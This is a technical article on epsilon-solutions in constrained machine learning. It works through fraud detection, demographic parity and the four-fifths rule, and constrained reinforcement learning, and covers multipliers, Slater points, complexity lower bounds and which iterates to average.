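# Epsilon-solutions in constrained machine learning: what is guaranteed when a safety or fairness metric must meet a limit

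## What does it mean to train a model under a hard requirement?

Training a machine learning model usually means searching for the parameters that make one number, the loss, as small as possible. The loss measures how badly the model performs on the data. For a fraud detector, it might be the share of fraudulent card payments the model lets through. Constrained learning adds a second number and puts a limit on it. A bank may want the detector that catches the most fraud among those that block at most 5% of legitimate payments. The second number tends to measure something people care about separately from accuracy, such as safety or the equal treatment of groups. The mathematics, the vocabulary and several of the algorithms come from constrained optimisation, a field much older than modern machine learning.

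Write w for the model's parameters, f(w) for the loss and g(w) for the constraint function. The problem is then:

minimise f(w) subject to g(w) ≤ 0.

A parameter setting with g(w) ≤ 0 is feasible, and strictly feasible if g(w) < 0. The feasible setting with the lowest loss is w*, and its loss is f*.

Any upper limit on a metric can be written as g(w) ≤ 0 by setting g(w) = metric(w) − c, where c is the limit. If the detector blocks 7% of honest payments and the limit is 5%, then g(w) = 0.02, and the constraint violation, max(0, g(w)), is two percentage points. At 4% blocked, g(w) = −0.01 and the violation is zero. A lower limit works the same way with the sign flipped, so "catch at least 90% of fraud" becomes 0.9 − (share caught) ≤ 0.

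Under a hard requirement, the training problem does not allow even a tiny violation of the limit, however much it would reduce the loss. The trained model may still violate the limit slightly, because practical algorithms usually aim for an epsilon-solution, which can miss both the best loss and the limit by a small amount epsilon.

### Three running examples

The fraud detector is an example of Neyman–Pearson classification, which limits one of the two kinds of mistake a two-class classifier can make and minimizes the other. It is named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who set up hypothesis testing this way. Here, f(w) is the loss on fraudulent payments, and g(w) is the loss on honest payments minus the limit.

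For fairness, the example is the demographic parity gap. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, define demographic parity as statistical independence between a classifier's prediction and a protected attribute such as race or sex. For a yes-or-no decision, that means every group has the same selection rate. They write each equality as a pair of inequalities, and then let the right-hand side rise from zero to some positive c to permit a small gap. With only two groups, A and B, it is simpler to compare the rates directly:

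g(w) = |rate_A(w) − rate_B(w)| − c.

If a hiring model selects 40% of one group and 33% of the other, and c is 0.05, then g(w) = 0.02. A model can meet such a limit and still be unfair. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a model can pass by selecting accurately from one group and at random from the other, provided the selection rates match. A perfectly accurate model fails exact parity whenever the true outcomes differ between groups. Equalized odds, a rival definition, avoids both problems by comparing the groups' selection rates among people with the same true outcome.

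The last example comes from reinforcement learning, where a model (a policy) chooses actions one after another and collects rewards. Suppose a warehouse robot earns reward for deliveries and must limit its collisions. Then f(w) is the negative of the expected reward, and g(w) is the expected number of collisions per shift minus a limit, say 2. Because the limit applies to the expected number, a robot that has no collisions in nine of every ten shifts and twenty in the other still meets it exactly.

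Neyman–Pearson classification, training under a fairness constraint and constrained reinforcement learning are standard test problems. *Variance Reduction for Stochastic Switching in Functionally Constrained Federated Optimization* (Upadhyay, Moon and colleagues, 2026) uses all three to evaluate a training method for data spread over many devices.

### Where a limit comes from: the four-fifths rule

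Optimisation theory takes c as given. Somebody has to choose it, and in US employment law there has long been a number to hand. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (1978), set out the four-fifths rule in guidelines on hiring tests that it adopted jointly with other federal agencies. If one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group, the agencies will generally treat that as evidence of adverse impact. With rates of 50% and 38% the ratio is 0.76, which falls short. As a constraint, this reads

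g(w) = 0.8 × (highest rate) − (lowest rate) ≤ 0,

and the example gives 0.40 − 0.38 = 0.02. Note that the rule limits a ratio, whereas the parity gap is a difference. When the top rate is 50%, four-fifths allows a gap of ten points; when it is 5%, only one.

The EEOC's four-fifths rule has exceptions in both directions. Smaller differences can still count as adverse impact if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not count if they are based on small numbers. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless describe the rule as something the EEOC "requires", and many engineers would code it as a hard constraint at 0.8. Such a constraint is sometimes stricter than the regulation and sometimes laxer.

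The rule's legal footing has also weakened. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), advised the EEOC that the guidelines are unconstitutional, mainly because they allow liability for unequal outcomes without regard to an employer's likely intent and because they push employers towards race-based decisions. The office also noted that the guidelines were "still in effect today". Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC's published agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. The four-fifths text would stay in force until then, though such dates often slip.

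Its repeal would not end the underlying liability, because the text of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal statute on employment discrimination, covers disparate impact. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue under it, as the National Law Review stresses. However, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) instructed its staff to close most investigations based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025, according to Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*.

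In its June opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel considers even race-neutral actions to be intentional discrimination when their purpose is to alter racial balance. Training a hiring model to meet a parity limit would seem to fit that description, so on this reading the constraint itself could create legal exposure. The theorems hold even for a limit that a court would strike down.

### Why not add the metric to the loss?

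A common alternative is to drop the limit and minimise a weighted sum, f(w) + μ × metric(w), for some weight μ that the engineer picks. This is easier to run, since any ordinary training algorithm will do. But it answers a different question. Suppose the bank can choose among three detectors:

| Detector | Fraud missed (loss) | Honest payments blocked (metric) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.04 |
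| C | 0.19 | 0.05 |

With a limit of 0.05, detectors B and C are feasible and C is the better one, so f* = 0.19. Minimising the weighted sum selects A when μ is below 2.5, which breaks the limit, and B when μ is above 2.5, which gives up more fraud detection than is needed to meet the limit. No value of μ selects C. The weighted sum does not include the limit of 0.05, and the break-even weight of 2.5 depends on the detectors available, so new data or a new model would require a new search for the weight.

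Penalty methods, which penalise only the excess over the limit, do select C here once the weight exceeds 3, but the weight still has to be chosen carefully. Upadhyay and colleagues describe a "tuning curse" in their experiments, where small penalties left the model infeasible and large ones made the optimisation so badly conditioned that it had difficulty converging.

If nobody can defend one particular limit over another, it may be more honest to use the weighted sum and specify a rate of exchange between fraud and inconvenience. The weighted sum also always has a solution, whereas a constrained problem may have none. Some fairness definitions contradict one another, so if a developer imposes several at once with tight limits, no useful model, or no model at all, may satisfy them.

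### The vocabulary of convex problems

Most of the guarantees in this field rest on a handful of concepts from convex optimisation. A problem with a single parameter is enough to show them all:

minimise f(w) = (w − 3)² subject to |w| ≤ 1, so that g(w) = |w| − 1.

The loss would like w to be 3, but the constraint stops it at 1. Hence w* = 1 and f* = 4.

A function is **convex** if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. Here f equals 4 at w = 1 and w = 5, and 0 at the midpoint, w = 3, which is below the line. Convexity is useful because any point lower than all its neighbours is also lower than every other point.

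**Subgradient.** Training algorithms need a slope to move w downhill, but g has a kink at w = 0 and no single slope there. A subgradient is the slope of any line that touches the graph at a given point and stays on or below it everywhere else. At the kink, every slope from −1 to 1 qualifies, while at w = 2 only the slope 1 does. Kinks are common in constrained learning, partly because the parity gap contains an absolute value.

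A **Lipschitz constant** G is a bound on how fast a function's value can change. If w stays between −2 and 4, the slope of f is at most 10 in absolute value, so G = 10 works for f, and moving w by 0.01 changes the loss by at most 0.1. For g the constant is 1. Without such a bound, one step of an algorithm could worsen a function's value by any amount.

To project a point is to replace it with the nearest feasible one. In the toy problem, 2.5 projects to 1. In the plane, the point (3, 4) projects onto the disc of radius 1 at (0.6, 0.8), which takes one division by the point's length. An algorithm that could project after every step would never violate the constraint. But realistic feasible sets are harder to project onto. There is no formula for the nearest neural network whose selection rates differ by at most five points. Upadhyay and colleagues note that finding the projection may mean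 solving another nontrivial constrained problem, so the methods they study take steps on f or on g and project only onto a simple outer set, such as a ball.

**Lagrangian and multiplier.** The Lagrangian folds the constraint into the objective at a price λ ≥ 0, the multiplier:

L(w, λ) = f(w) + λ g(w).

In the toy problem, λ = 2 is too small, because the w that minimises L is then 2, which breaks the limit. At λ = 6 the minimiser is 0, which is feasible but has a loss of 9. At λ = 4 the minimiser is exactly w* = 1, so the optimal multiplier λ* is 4. This resembles the weighted sum, except that the limit determines λ. Agarwal and colleagues describe the search for λ* as a game in which one player chooses the classifier to lower L and the other chooses λ to raise it.

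The optimal multiplier λ* also measures how quickly the best loss falls as the limit is relaxed. Here λ* is 4, so relaxing the limit from 1 to 1.01 lowers the best loss by about 4 times 0.01, from 4 to 3.9601. A large λ* means that relaxing the limit slightly would lower the loss a lot.

A **Slater point** is a point w_s that satisfies the constraint with room to spare, so that g(w_s) = −s for some positive margin s. In the toy problem, w_s = 0 has margin 1. The running examples often have trivial Slater points. A detector that blocks nothing has a margin equal to the whole 5% limit, and a hiring model that gives everyone the same answer has a parity gap of zero, so its margin is c. In the third example, a robot that never moves may be a Slater point, provided that parked robots have no collisions. Exact demographic parity (c = 0) has no Slater point because g is then the absolute gap, which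 cannot be negative, so theorems that require a Slater point do not apply.

For their main guarantees, Upadhyay and colleagues make the typical assumptions that f and g are convex and have the same Lipschitz constant, and that w stays within a bounded convex set.

### The metric and its stand-in

Real requirements seldom have these convenient properties. In the hiring example, suppose the model selects anyone whose predicted probability of success is at least 0.5. A small change in w usually moves nobody across this threshold, so the selection rate stays the same. When a larger change does move someone across, the rate jumps. The slope of the rate is therefore zero almost everywhere, so a training algorithm can't use it to work out how to adjust w.

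The usual remedy is to constrain something smoother, such as the average predicted probability in each group. But two groups can have the same average and very different selection rates. Suppose the model selects applicants whose predicted probability is above 0.5. All ten applicants in group A have a probability of 0.55, while in group B five have 0.95 and five have 0.15. Both averages are 0.55, so the constraint is satisfied, yet the model selects all ten applicants from A and only five from B. The selection rates differ by 50 percentage points, and their ratio is 0.5, below the four-fifths rule's minimum of 0.8. The averages can also differ when the selection rates are equal. If everyone in A has 0.9 and everyone in B has 0.6, the averages differ by 0.3, but the model selects everyone.

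A smooth constraint is not necessarily convex. For example, the average probability from a standard logistic model is smooth in w but not convex. To get a convex constraint, one can compare the groups' average raw scores, before the model turns them into probabilities. For a linear model, the difference in average scores is linear in w, so its absolute value is convex. But this difference is less directly related to who gets selected. Agarwal and colleagues criticize earlier work for enforcing such weaker conditions, including a lack of correlation between prediction and group, because the resulting fairness guarantees typically hold only under strong assumptions about the data.

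Neyman–Pearson classification is easier to handle because the stand-in can be an upper bound on the metric. Suppose the detector blocks a payment when its score s is zero or more, and we give each honest payment the hinge loss, max(0, 1 + s). The loss is at least 1 for every blocked honest payment and never negative, so if it averages at most 0.05, the detector blocks at most 5% of honest payments. The constraint is conservative, though. It rules out a detector that gives every honest payment a score of −0.9, which blocks none of them but has an average loss of 0.1, twice the limit. This approach does not carry over simply to the parity gap, because one group's rate is subtracted, and overestimating that rate makes the gap look smaller.

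Agarwal and colleagues instead keep the real selection rates and allow a randomised classifier, which draws one classifier from a set, with fixed probabilities, for each prediction. Its error and selection rates are weighted averages of those of its members, so they are linear in the probabilities, even though they may be jagged in w. Mixing can also lower the best achievable loss. In the bank's table, using detector A for a quarter of payments and B for the rest blocks exactly 5% of honest payments and misses 17.5% of fraud, compared with 19% for C. The approach needs a subroutine that finds the best single classifier when some mistakes count more than others. This is a hard problem for many model families, and practical subroutines tend to minimise a smooth substitute for the error.

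## What is an epsilon-solution, and why settle for one?

An epsilon-solution is a parameter setting w̄ that satisfies two inequalities for some small positive number ε:

f(w̄) − f* ≤ ε and g(w̄) ≤ ε.

The difference f(w̄) − f* is the optimality gap, the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the best loss of any feasible model. The bar over w denotes an average, because many algorithms return the average of the parameter settings they passed through. Upadhyay, Moon and Hashemi (2025) make an epsilon-solution the goal of training in *Switching Gradient Methods for Constrained Federated Optimization*.

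If the bank in the earlier example mixes its detectors at random, the best permitted mixture misses 17.5% of fraud. With ε = 0.01, an epsilon-solution may miss up to 18.5% of fraud and block up to 6% of honest payments, although the limit is 5%. A detector that misses 18% of fraud and blocks 5.5% of honest payments therefore qualifies, but one that blocks 7% does not, even if it misses only 12.5% of fraud.

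The bank can measure how many payments its detector blocks, at least on its own data, but it can't measure the gap because it doesn't know f*. Instead, it normally relies on a theorem which shows that if f and g have certain properties, the output after a certain number of steps is an epsilon-solution. The bank can also bound f* from below. For any multiplier λ ≥ 0, the smallest value of f(w) + λg(w) over all w is at most f*, because λg(w*) is zero or negative. Subtracting that smallest value from f(w̄) gives an upper limit on the gap. However, *Primal subgradient methods with predefined stepsizes* (2023) notes that finding the smallest value for a single λ can take as much computation as solving the original problem.

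### Two tolerances, two units

By convention, both inequalities use the same ε, but its units differ. It is an amount of loss in f(w̄) − f* ≤ ε and an amount of the metric, such as a share of payments or a number of collisions, in g(w̄) ≤ ε. If the bank writes its constraint in shares, g(w) = blocked − 0.05, then ε = 0.01 lets it block up to 6% of honest payments. If it uses percentage points instead, g(w) = 100 × blocked − 5, the feasible detectors and the best one among them stay the same, but ε = 0.01 allows only 5.01%. A regulator therefore needs the formula for g to tell how much violation a given ε allows.

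Separate tolerances for the gap and the violation avoid the problem. *Primal-dual subgradient method for constrained convex optimization problems* (Metel and Takeda, 2020) calls a point (ε1, ε2)-optimal if its gap is at most ε1 and its violation at most ε2. *Solving Convex Smooth Function Constrained Optimization Is Almost As Easy As Unconstrained* (Zhang and Lan, 2026) keeps one ε but requires the violation to be at most ε/c. The constant c ≥ 1 expresses how much more the modeller minds a violation than a higher loss. Setting c = 100 has the same effect as measuring the violation in percentage points instead of shares.

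With several constraints, one also has to decide how to combine the violations. Metel and Takeda use the largest violation, while Zhang and Lan use the Euclidean norm of all the violations. If a model exceeds four limits by 0.01 each, the largest violation is 0.01 but the norm is √(4 × 0.0001) = 0.02, so at a tolerance of 0.01 the model passes only under Metel and Takeda's measure.

The tolerance is easily confused with the limit. In an experiment on breast cancer data, Upadhyay and colleagues define g as the average logistic loss on one class, with no limit subtracted, and set ε = 0.1. This is in effect a limit of 0.1 with a tolerance of zero. Logistic loss is always positive, so no model satisfies g(w) ≤ 0 and there is no f* to compare with.

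### A loss better than the best permitted loss

The optimality gap can be negative, because an epsilon-solution need not be feasible and its loss can then be lower than f*. Consider

minimise f(w) = (w − 2)² subject to g(w) = w − 1 ≤ 0.

Here w* = 1 and f* = 1. At w = 1.05, the violation is 0.05 and the loss is 0.95² = 0.9025, so the gap is −0.0975.

How far below f* can the loss go? At the price λ*, w* minimises the Lagrangian, so for every w

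f(w) + λ* g(w) ≥ f(w*) + λ* g(w*).

The last term is zero. Either the limit binds, and g(w*) = 0, or the limit makes no difference, and λ* = 0. The right-hand side is therefore f*, and if g(w) ≤ ε, rearranging gives

f(w) − f* ≥ −λ* g(w) ≥ −λ* ε.

Metel and Takeda use an inequality of this kind, extended to several constraints, to prove that their algorithm converges. In the example, f has slope −2 and g has slope 1 at w = 1, so λ* = 2. With ε = 0.05, the bound is −0.1 and the actual gap is −0.0975.

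For the bank's mixtures, the bound holds with equality. Between detectors A and B, each extra percentage point of honest payments blocked reduces missed fraud by 2.5 points, so λ* = 2.5. A half-and-half mixture blocks 6% of honest payments and misses 15% of fraud. Its violation is 0.01 and its gap is 0.15 − 0.175 = −0.025, which is −λ* times the violation. The mixture misses less fraud than any permitted detector only because it breaks the limit, which the fraud figure alone doesn't show.

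A Slater point puts a ceiling on λ*, even when nobody knows λ* itself. Substituting w_s, where g(w_s) = −s, into f(w) + λ* g(w) ≥ f* gives

λ* ≤ (f(w_s) − f*) / s.

*Primal subgradient methods with predefined stepsizes* uses the version of this bound for several constraints. In the example, w_s = 0 gives λ* ≤ 3, and w_s = 0.5 gives λ* ≤ 2.5. The bank can use a detector that blocks nothing, which misses all fraud and has a margin of 0.05. Since f* can't be below zero, λ* is at most 1/0.05 = 20. With ε = 0.001, an epsilon-solution's miss rate can be at most two percentage points below f*. The true figure is a quarter of a point, so the bound is loose, but the bank can compute it without knowing f*.

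Overlooking the sign of the gap can break a proof. In *Safe-EF*, Islamov, As and Fatkhullin (2025) analyse an algorithm for training on many devices that send each other compressed messages. In one step of the analysis for noisy data, they take a bound on a weighted sum of gaps and replace the varying weights with a single lower value. Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), who propose a competing method, object that this works only if no gap is negative. For example, gaps of 1.2 and −1 with weights 0.5 and 1 add up to −0.4, but with a weight of 0.5 on both they add up to +0.1, so an upper bound of zero on the first sum does not hold for the second. The technique came from work on problems without functional constraints, where the gap cannot be negative because the comparison point has the lowest loss of all.

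### A small violation is not a small distance

Both inequalities in the definition bound function values. They do not directly limit how far w̄ is from the feasible set or from w*.

Let f(w) = w and g(w) = w². The only feasible point is 0, so f* = 0. With ε = 0.01, the constraint condition allows every w from −0.1 to 0.1. At w = −0.1, the violation is only 0.01, but the distance from the feasible set is 0.1. The gap f(w) − f* is −0.1, which is ten times the tolerance in size. Reducing ε a hundredfold, to 0.0001, reduces the maximum distance only tenfold, to 0.01.

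The bound −λ*ε does not apply here because no multiplier exists. A multiplier λ would have to satisfy w + λw² ≥ 0 for every w, but at w = −1/(2λ) the left-hand side is −1/(4λ), which is negative however large λ is. There is also no Slater point, since w² is never below zero.

When g is convex and has a Slater point w_s, with g(w_s) ≤ −s < 0, we can bound the distance from an ε-solution to a feasible point. Suppose g(w̄) ≤ ε, and move a fraction θ of the way from w̄ to w_s. By convexity, the constraint value at the new point is at most (1 − θ)ε − θs, which is zero when θ = ε/(ε + s). So the distance from w̄ to the nearest feasible point is at most ε/(ε + s) times the distance from w̄ to w_s. With s = 0.05 and ε = 0.001, that fraction is about 2%.

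A Slater point is sufficient but not necessary for a multiplier λ to exist. If f(w) = w and g(w) = |w|, again only 0 is feasible, but λ = 1 works because w + |w| is never negative. The distance to the feasible set also equals the violation. Requiring two groups' average scores to be exactly equal under a linear model is a similarly harmless constraint. Metel and Takeda therefore allow linear equality constraints and require a margin only on the inequalities.

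A simple bilevel problem, which is to minimise f among all the minimisers of another function φ, never has a Slater point. An example is finding the model with the smallest parity gap among all those with the lowest training loss. The constraint is φ(w) − φ* ≤ 0, where φ* is the lowest value of φ, so the left-hand side can never be negative. *Methodology and first-order algorithms for solving nonsmooth and non-strongly convex bilevel optimization* (2022) warns that standard multiplier-based methods may fail on such problems, and that the difficulty persists when φ* is known to high accuracy but not exactly.

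The bilevel case also gives a reason why the definition bounds the gap only from above. *Functionally Constrained Algorithm Solves Convex Simple Bilevel Problems* (2024) proves that a stricter goal, bringing the loss within ε of f* from both sides, is intractable for first-order algorithms that move only along coordinates the gradients have revealed. For any number of steps T, there is a smooth problem whose solution lies within distance 1 of the start, but on which the loss stays at its starting value for all T steps, at least 1/48 away from f*. The paper therefore uses "weak" solutions, which bound the gap only from above. According to the paper, two-sided guarantees in earlier work need an extra condition on the constraint, called a Hölderian error bound, which limits the distance to the feasible set by a power of the violation. The constraint g(w) = w² meets such a condition because the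 distance equals the square root of the violation.

Even a feasible epsilon-solution can be far from w*. If the loss is nearly flat around its minimum, very different parameters give almost the same loss. Two hiring models can match on loss and on both selection rates while selecting different people, and if one is an epsilon-solution, so is the other.

### Why not project?

Projecting after every step would prevent violations, but each projection means solving another constrained problem with the same g. If g is an average over a million honest payments and each projection takes 50 evaluations of g, ten thousand training steps need half a million passes over the payments. When g is an expectation over a whole population, the algorithm usually can't compute even one value of g exactly. Lan and Zhou (2016), in *Algorithms for Stochastic Optimization with Expectation Constraints*, call projection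 in this setting "computationally prohibitive".

As a compromise, Zhang and Lan's method replaces every constraint with a linear approximation at each step and takes the best step that satisfies the approximations. In common cases this is a quadratic program, which has reliable solvers. But a convex function lies on or above its tangents, so a point can satisfy the approximation and still violate the real constraint. For example, if the constraint is g(w) ≤ 0 with g(w) = w² − 1, the tangent at w = 2 is 3 + 4(w − 2). The approximation permits any w up to 1.25, while the real constraint permits w only up to 1. At w = 1.25 the violation is still about 0.56, so the method has to approach the limit over many steps.

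Even exact projection would remove only the violation. The projected algorithm would still have to reduce the loss to f*, and the number of steps needed grows quickly with the required accuracy.

### What accuracy costs

A first-order method learns about a function only by choosing points and receiving the function's value and a subgradient at each. The number of such queries is its oracle complexity. For convex functions with kinks, the best possible worst-case guarantee after T queries is known very precisely. Drori and Teboulle (2014), in *An optimal variant of Kelley's cutting-plane method*, give a method whose gap is at most

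DG/√T,

where D is the distance from the start to the solution and G is the Lipschitz constant. They also prove that no first-order method can promise less when the number of parameters is at least T. Their method lets the user choose at every step between an elaborate update and a plain subgradient step. The guarantee holds whatever the user chooses, so the plain subgradient method, with a fixed step size of D/(G√T) and an averaged output, already attains it. Against the worst function in the class, cleverer use of subgradients can't improve even the constant.

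Making DG/√T equal to ε takes T = (DG/ε)² steps, so ten times the accuracy requires a hundred times as many steps. If DG = 1, a gap of 0.1 takes 100 steps and a gap of 0.001 takes a million.

The idea behind the lower bound is to build a function that gives away only one coordinate per query. Let w have T + 1 coordinates, start at zero, stay within distance D of the start, and take

f(w) = G × max(w₁, w₂, …, w_{T+1}).

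The best choice lowers every coordinate equally, to −D/√(T+1), so f* = −GD/√(T+1). But at the start all the coordinates tie for the maximum, so a slope in any one of them is a valid subgradient. In the worst case, the first query returns the slope in w₁ alone. After the algorithm lowers w₁, the next query returns the slope in w₂. Each query reveals at most one new coordinate, so after T queries at least one of the T+1 coordinates is still zero. The maximum is therefore at least zero, and the gap from f* is at least GD/√(T+1). With D = G = 1 and 99 queries, the best choice sets every coordinate to −0.1, and the algorithm is still at least 0.1 above the minimum.

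This argument assumes that the algorithm moves only in directions it has seen. *Lower Bound for Randomized First Order Convex Optimization* (2017) explains that guessing other directions doesn't help a deterministic algorithm, because an adversary can rotate the function to make those directions useless. The paper then constructs hard functions for randomized algorithms.

The bound has two important exceptions. The first is when there are few parameters, because the algorithm soon runs out of new coordinates. For d parameters, *Lectures on optimization* (2026) gives a lower bound of order d × log(DG/ε), where D now measures the size of the search region. Cutting-plane methods, which use each subgradient to discard part of the region, come close to this bound. The second exception is when f and g are convex and smooth, meaning that their gradients change gradually. Zhang and Lan's method then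 needs only on the order of 1/√ε gradient evaluations, and they prove a matching lower bound. The table ignores constant factors and sets DG and the smoothness constants to 1.

| ε | Kinks, many parameters | Kinks, 30 parameters | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 69 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 138 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 207 | 32 |

The breast cancer data that Upadhyay and colleagues use have 30 features, so fitting their linear model is a small problem, and a logistic loss is also smooth. A bank with a similar model could solve its problem to many decimal places. With ten million parameters, however, the subgradient method needs far fewer queries. For ε = 0.01, it needs 10,000, while the formula d × log(DG/ε) gives about 46 million.

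Even when a problem is smooth, high accuracy can take a lot of computation. With many constraints, Zhang and Lan's scalable version still needs of order 1/ε matrix-vector multiplications, so ten times the accuracy takes ten times as many. For smooth problems without functional constraints, *The exact information-based complexity of smooth convex minimization* (2016) also describes first-order methods as practical when moderate accuracy is enough. The hinge loss and the absolute value in a parity gap have kinks, so problems that use them aren't smooth.

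A stricter tolerance on the metric can also increase the number of steps needed for the guarantee, (DG/ε)². Multiplying g by 10 makes a given ε ten times as strict for the constraint, but it also makes g ten times as steep. If f and g started with the same Lipschitz constant, G becomes ten times as large, and the guarantee requires a hundred times as many steps.

### The lower bound for constraint violation

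So far the lower bound concerns the loss alone. An algorithm might still keep the violation far below DG/√T by accepting a worse loss. On some problems it can't, and Islamov and colleagues show this with a short argument in the proof of their Theorem 1. They take a function f that is hard to minimise and set

g(w) = f(w) − min f.

With this constraint, only a minimiser of f is feasible, so f* is the minimum of f, and the constraint value equals the optimality gap at every w. The two functions also have identical subgradients, so querying g gives no direction that querying f would not. Any lower bound on the gap is therefore also a lower bound on the violation. In the example with 100 coordinates, g(w) = max(w₁, …, w₁₀₀) + 0.1, and after 99 queries both the gap and the violation are at least 0.1.

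Islamov and colleagues state the theorem for compressed communication. A number δ between 0 and 1 measures how accurate the compression is, with 1 meaning no loss, and for δ ≤ 0.3 their lower bound on both quantities is of order DG/√(δT). The objections that Upadhyay and colleagues raised in 2026 do not affect this result, Theorem 1, because they concern how well one algorithm, *Safe-EF*, performs. Apart from the negative gaps, they object to Theorem 2, an upper bound for *Safe-EF*. When the compression is random, its proof bounds an average over many runs and then draws conclusions about which steps occur in a single run. The proof of Theorem 1 constructs a hard problem for all algorithms of a certain class and uses neither of the disputed arguments.

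The theorem assumes that no subgradient is longer than G, but the hard function's slope at the starting point is G√T/(1 + √(δT)), which can exceed G. For δ = 0.25 and T = 100, it is about 1.67G. Taking the maximum over about 5δT coordinates instead of T seems to fix this, because the random compression lets through only about δT new coordinates. Training without compression doesn't need the fix, because setting g = f − min f works just as well with the classical hard function.

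The lower bound rules out any guarantee that the violation will shrink faster than 1/√T on every convex problem with these constants. But the hard problem has no Slater point, meaning a model that meets the limit with a margin, because g is never negative. When such a model exists, an algorithm can aim for a stricter limit than the real one and end with no violation, though with somewhat higher loss. The bank has such a model in the detector that blocks nothing, so the lower bound doesn't rule out meeting its 5% limit exactly.

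### The limit itself is an estimate

Even an exact, instant solver would solve only the problem defined by the data. Suppose the bank estimates its blocking rate from 10,000 honest payments. If the true rate is 5%, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), or about 0.22 percentage points. An ε of 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points, is already less than half of that. Reducing ε to 0.0001 could take a hundred times as many steps, and the bank would still not know the true rate to within 0.1 percentage points.

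Lan and Zhou point out that replacing an expectation with a sample average can leave the exact problem with no feasible point. Suppose the average loss on some group must be at most 0.100, and the lowest any model can achieve on the whole population is 0.099. In a particular sample, the lowest achievable average might be 0.102. A solver that enforces g(w) ≤ 0 would then correctly report that no model meets the limit on the sample, although one does on the population. With a tolerance of 0.005 on the constraint, it would return a model.

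## Why is an average of the iterates returned, and in what sense is it feasible?

A training run passes through a sequence of parameter settings w₁, w₂, …, w_T, called the iterates, and the user has to decide which model to keep. Most guarantees for constrained problems apply to an average of the iterates rather than to the last one, because their proofs bound the total excess loss over the run. Dividing that total by the number of steps bounds the mean excess loss, but it doesn't show which individual iterates are good.

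The constraint raises a further difficulty because a set of iterates can be "within the limit on average" in several ways, some more reassuring than others.

### Three senses of feasibility

Suppose an algorithm averages n of its iterates. The strongest property one could ask for is that every one of them meets the tolerance:

g(w_t) ≤ ε for each of the n iterates.

A weaker one is that the mean of their constraint values meets it:

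(1/n) Σ g(w_t) ≤ ε.

The definition of an epsilon-solution asks only that the model with the averaged parameters, w̄ = (1/n) Σ w_t, meets it:

g(w̄) ≤ ε.

If none of the values exceeds ε, their mean can't exceed it either. And if g is convex, a low mean value ensures a low value at the mean, by Jensen's inequality:

g(w̄) ≤ (1/n) Σ g(w_t).

Let u be a subgradient of g at w̄. The linear function it defines there never exceeds g, so g(w_t) ≥ g(w̄) + u·(w_t − w̄) for every t. The differences w_t − w̄ average to zero, so averaging both sides over t shows that g(w̄) is at most the mean of the g(w_t). The argument also works for weighted averages, as long as the weights are non-negative and add up to one. Applied to f, it shows that the averaged model's loss is at most the mean loss.

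Neither implication works in reverse. If g(w) = w − 1, the iterates 0.6 and 1.4 have constraint values of −0.4 and 0.4. The mean constraint value is zero and the averaged model w̄ = 1 is feasible, but the iterate 1.4 violates the limit by 0.4. If g(w) = |w| − 1, the iterates −3 and 3 both have a constraint value of 2, so the mean is too high, but the averaged model w̄ = 0 is feasible, with a value of −1.

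The property that matters depends on how the models are used. A bank that deploys one averaged detector needs only g(w̄) ≤ ε. If it draws one of the iterates at random for each payment, as with a randomised classifier, its long-run blocking rate is the mean of the iterates' rates, whether or not g is convex. A robot that works in the warehouse while it is still learning uses every iterate, so it can exceed the limit on some days even if the average over all iterates is low.

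In constrained reinforcement learning, the standard guarantees are for a mixture policy, which runs one of the policies from training, chosen at random. Suppose a robot is limited to an average of two collisions per shift, and half the policies cause none while the other half cause four. The mixture meets the limit exactly, but half of all draws select a policy that causes twice the permitted number of collisions. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, call reliance on such mixtures potentially dangerous for this reason.

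### What goes into the average

Switching gradient methods step on the loss when g(w_t) ≤ ε and on the constraint otherwise. Upadhyay, Moon and Hashemi (2025), in *Optimization via First-Order Switching Methods*, average only the iterates with g(w_t) ≤ ε. When the loss and g are convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the average also meets this tolerance and that its loss is at most the mean loss of those iterates. The harder part of the proof is to show that at least one iterate qualifies and that the qualifying iterates have a low enough mean loss. Both hold if ε = DG/√T and the step size is D/(G√T). Picking a qualifying iterate at random instead of averaging also guarantees a constraint value of at most ε, but the loss then meets the tolerance only in expectation.

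Other algorithms use other rules, and a short run shows how much the choice can matter. Let the problem be to minimize f(w) = −w subject to g(w) = w − 1 ≤ 0, which has solution w* = 1 and optimal value f* = −1, and set ε = 0.2. Starting from 0.6 with step sizes 0.4, 0.35, 0.2 and 0.1, a switching method visits 0.6, 1.0, 1.35, 1.15 and 1.25. Three of these points (0.6, 1.0 and 1.15) are nearly feasible, meaning g is at most 0.2.

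| Output | w | Constraint value g(w) | Gap f(w) − f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all five iterates | 1.07 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| Mean of the nearly feasible ones | 0.92 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| The same, weighted by step size | 0.83 | −0.17 | 0.17 |
| The same, with soft-switching weights | 0.87 | −0.13 | 0.13 |
| Best nearly feasible iterate | 1.15 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Last iterate | 1.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

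In this example, only the last of the five iterates is not an epsilon-solution. The mean of all five is one because the run started near the limit. If the run had started from w = 10 with steps of 0.1, it would have needed 88 steps to become nearly feasible, and the mean of its first 100 iterates would be about 5, which is too large to be nearly feasible.

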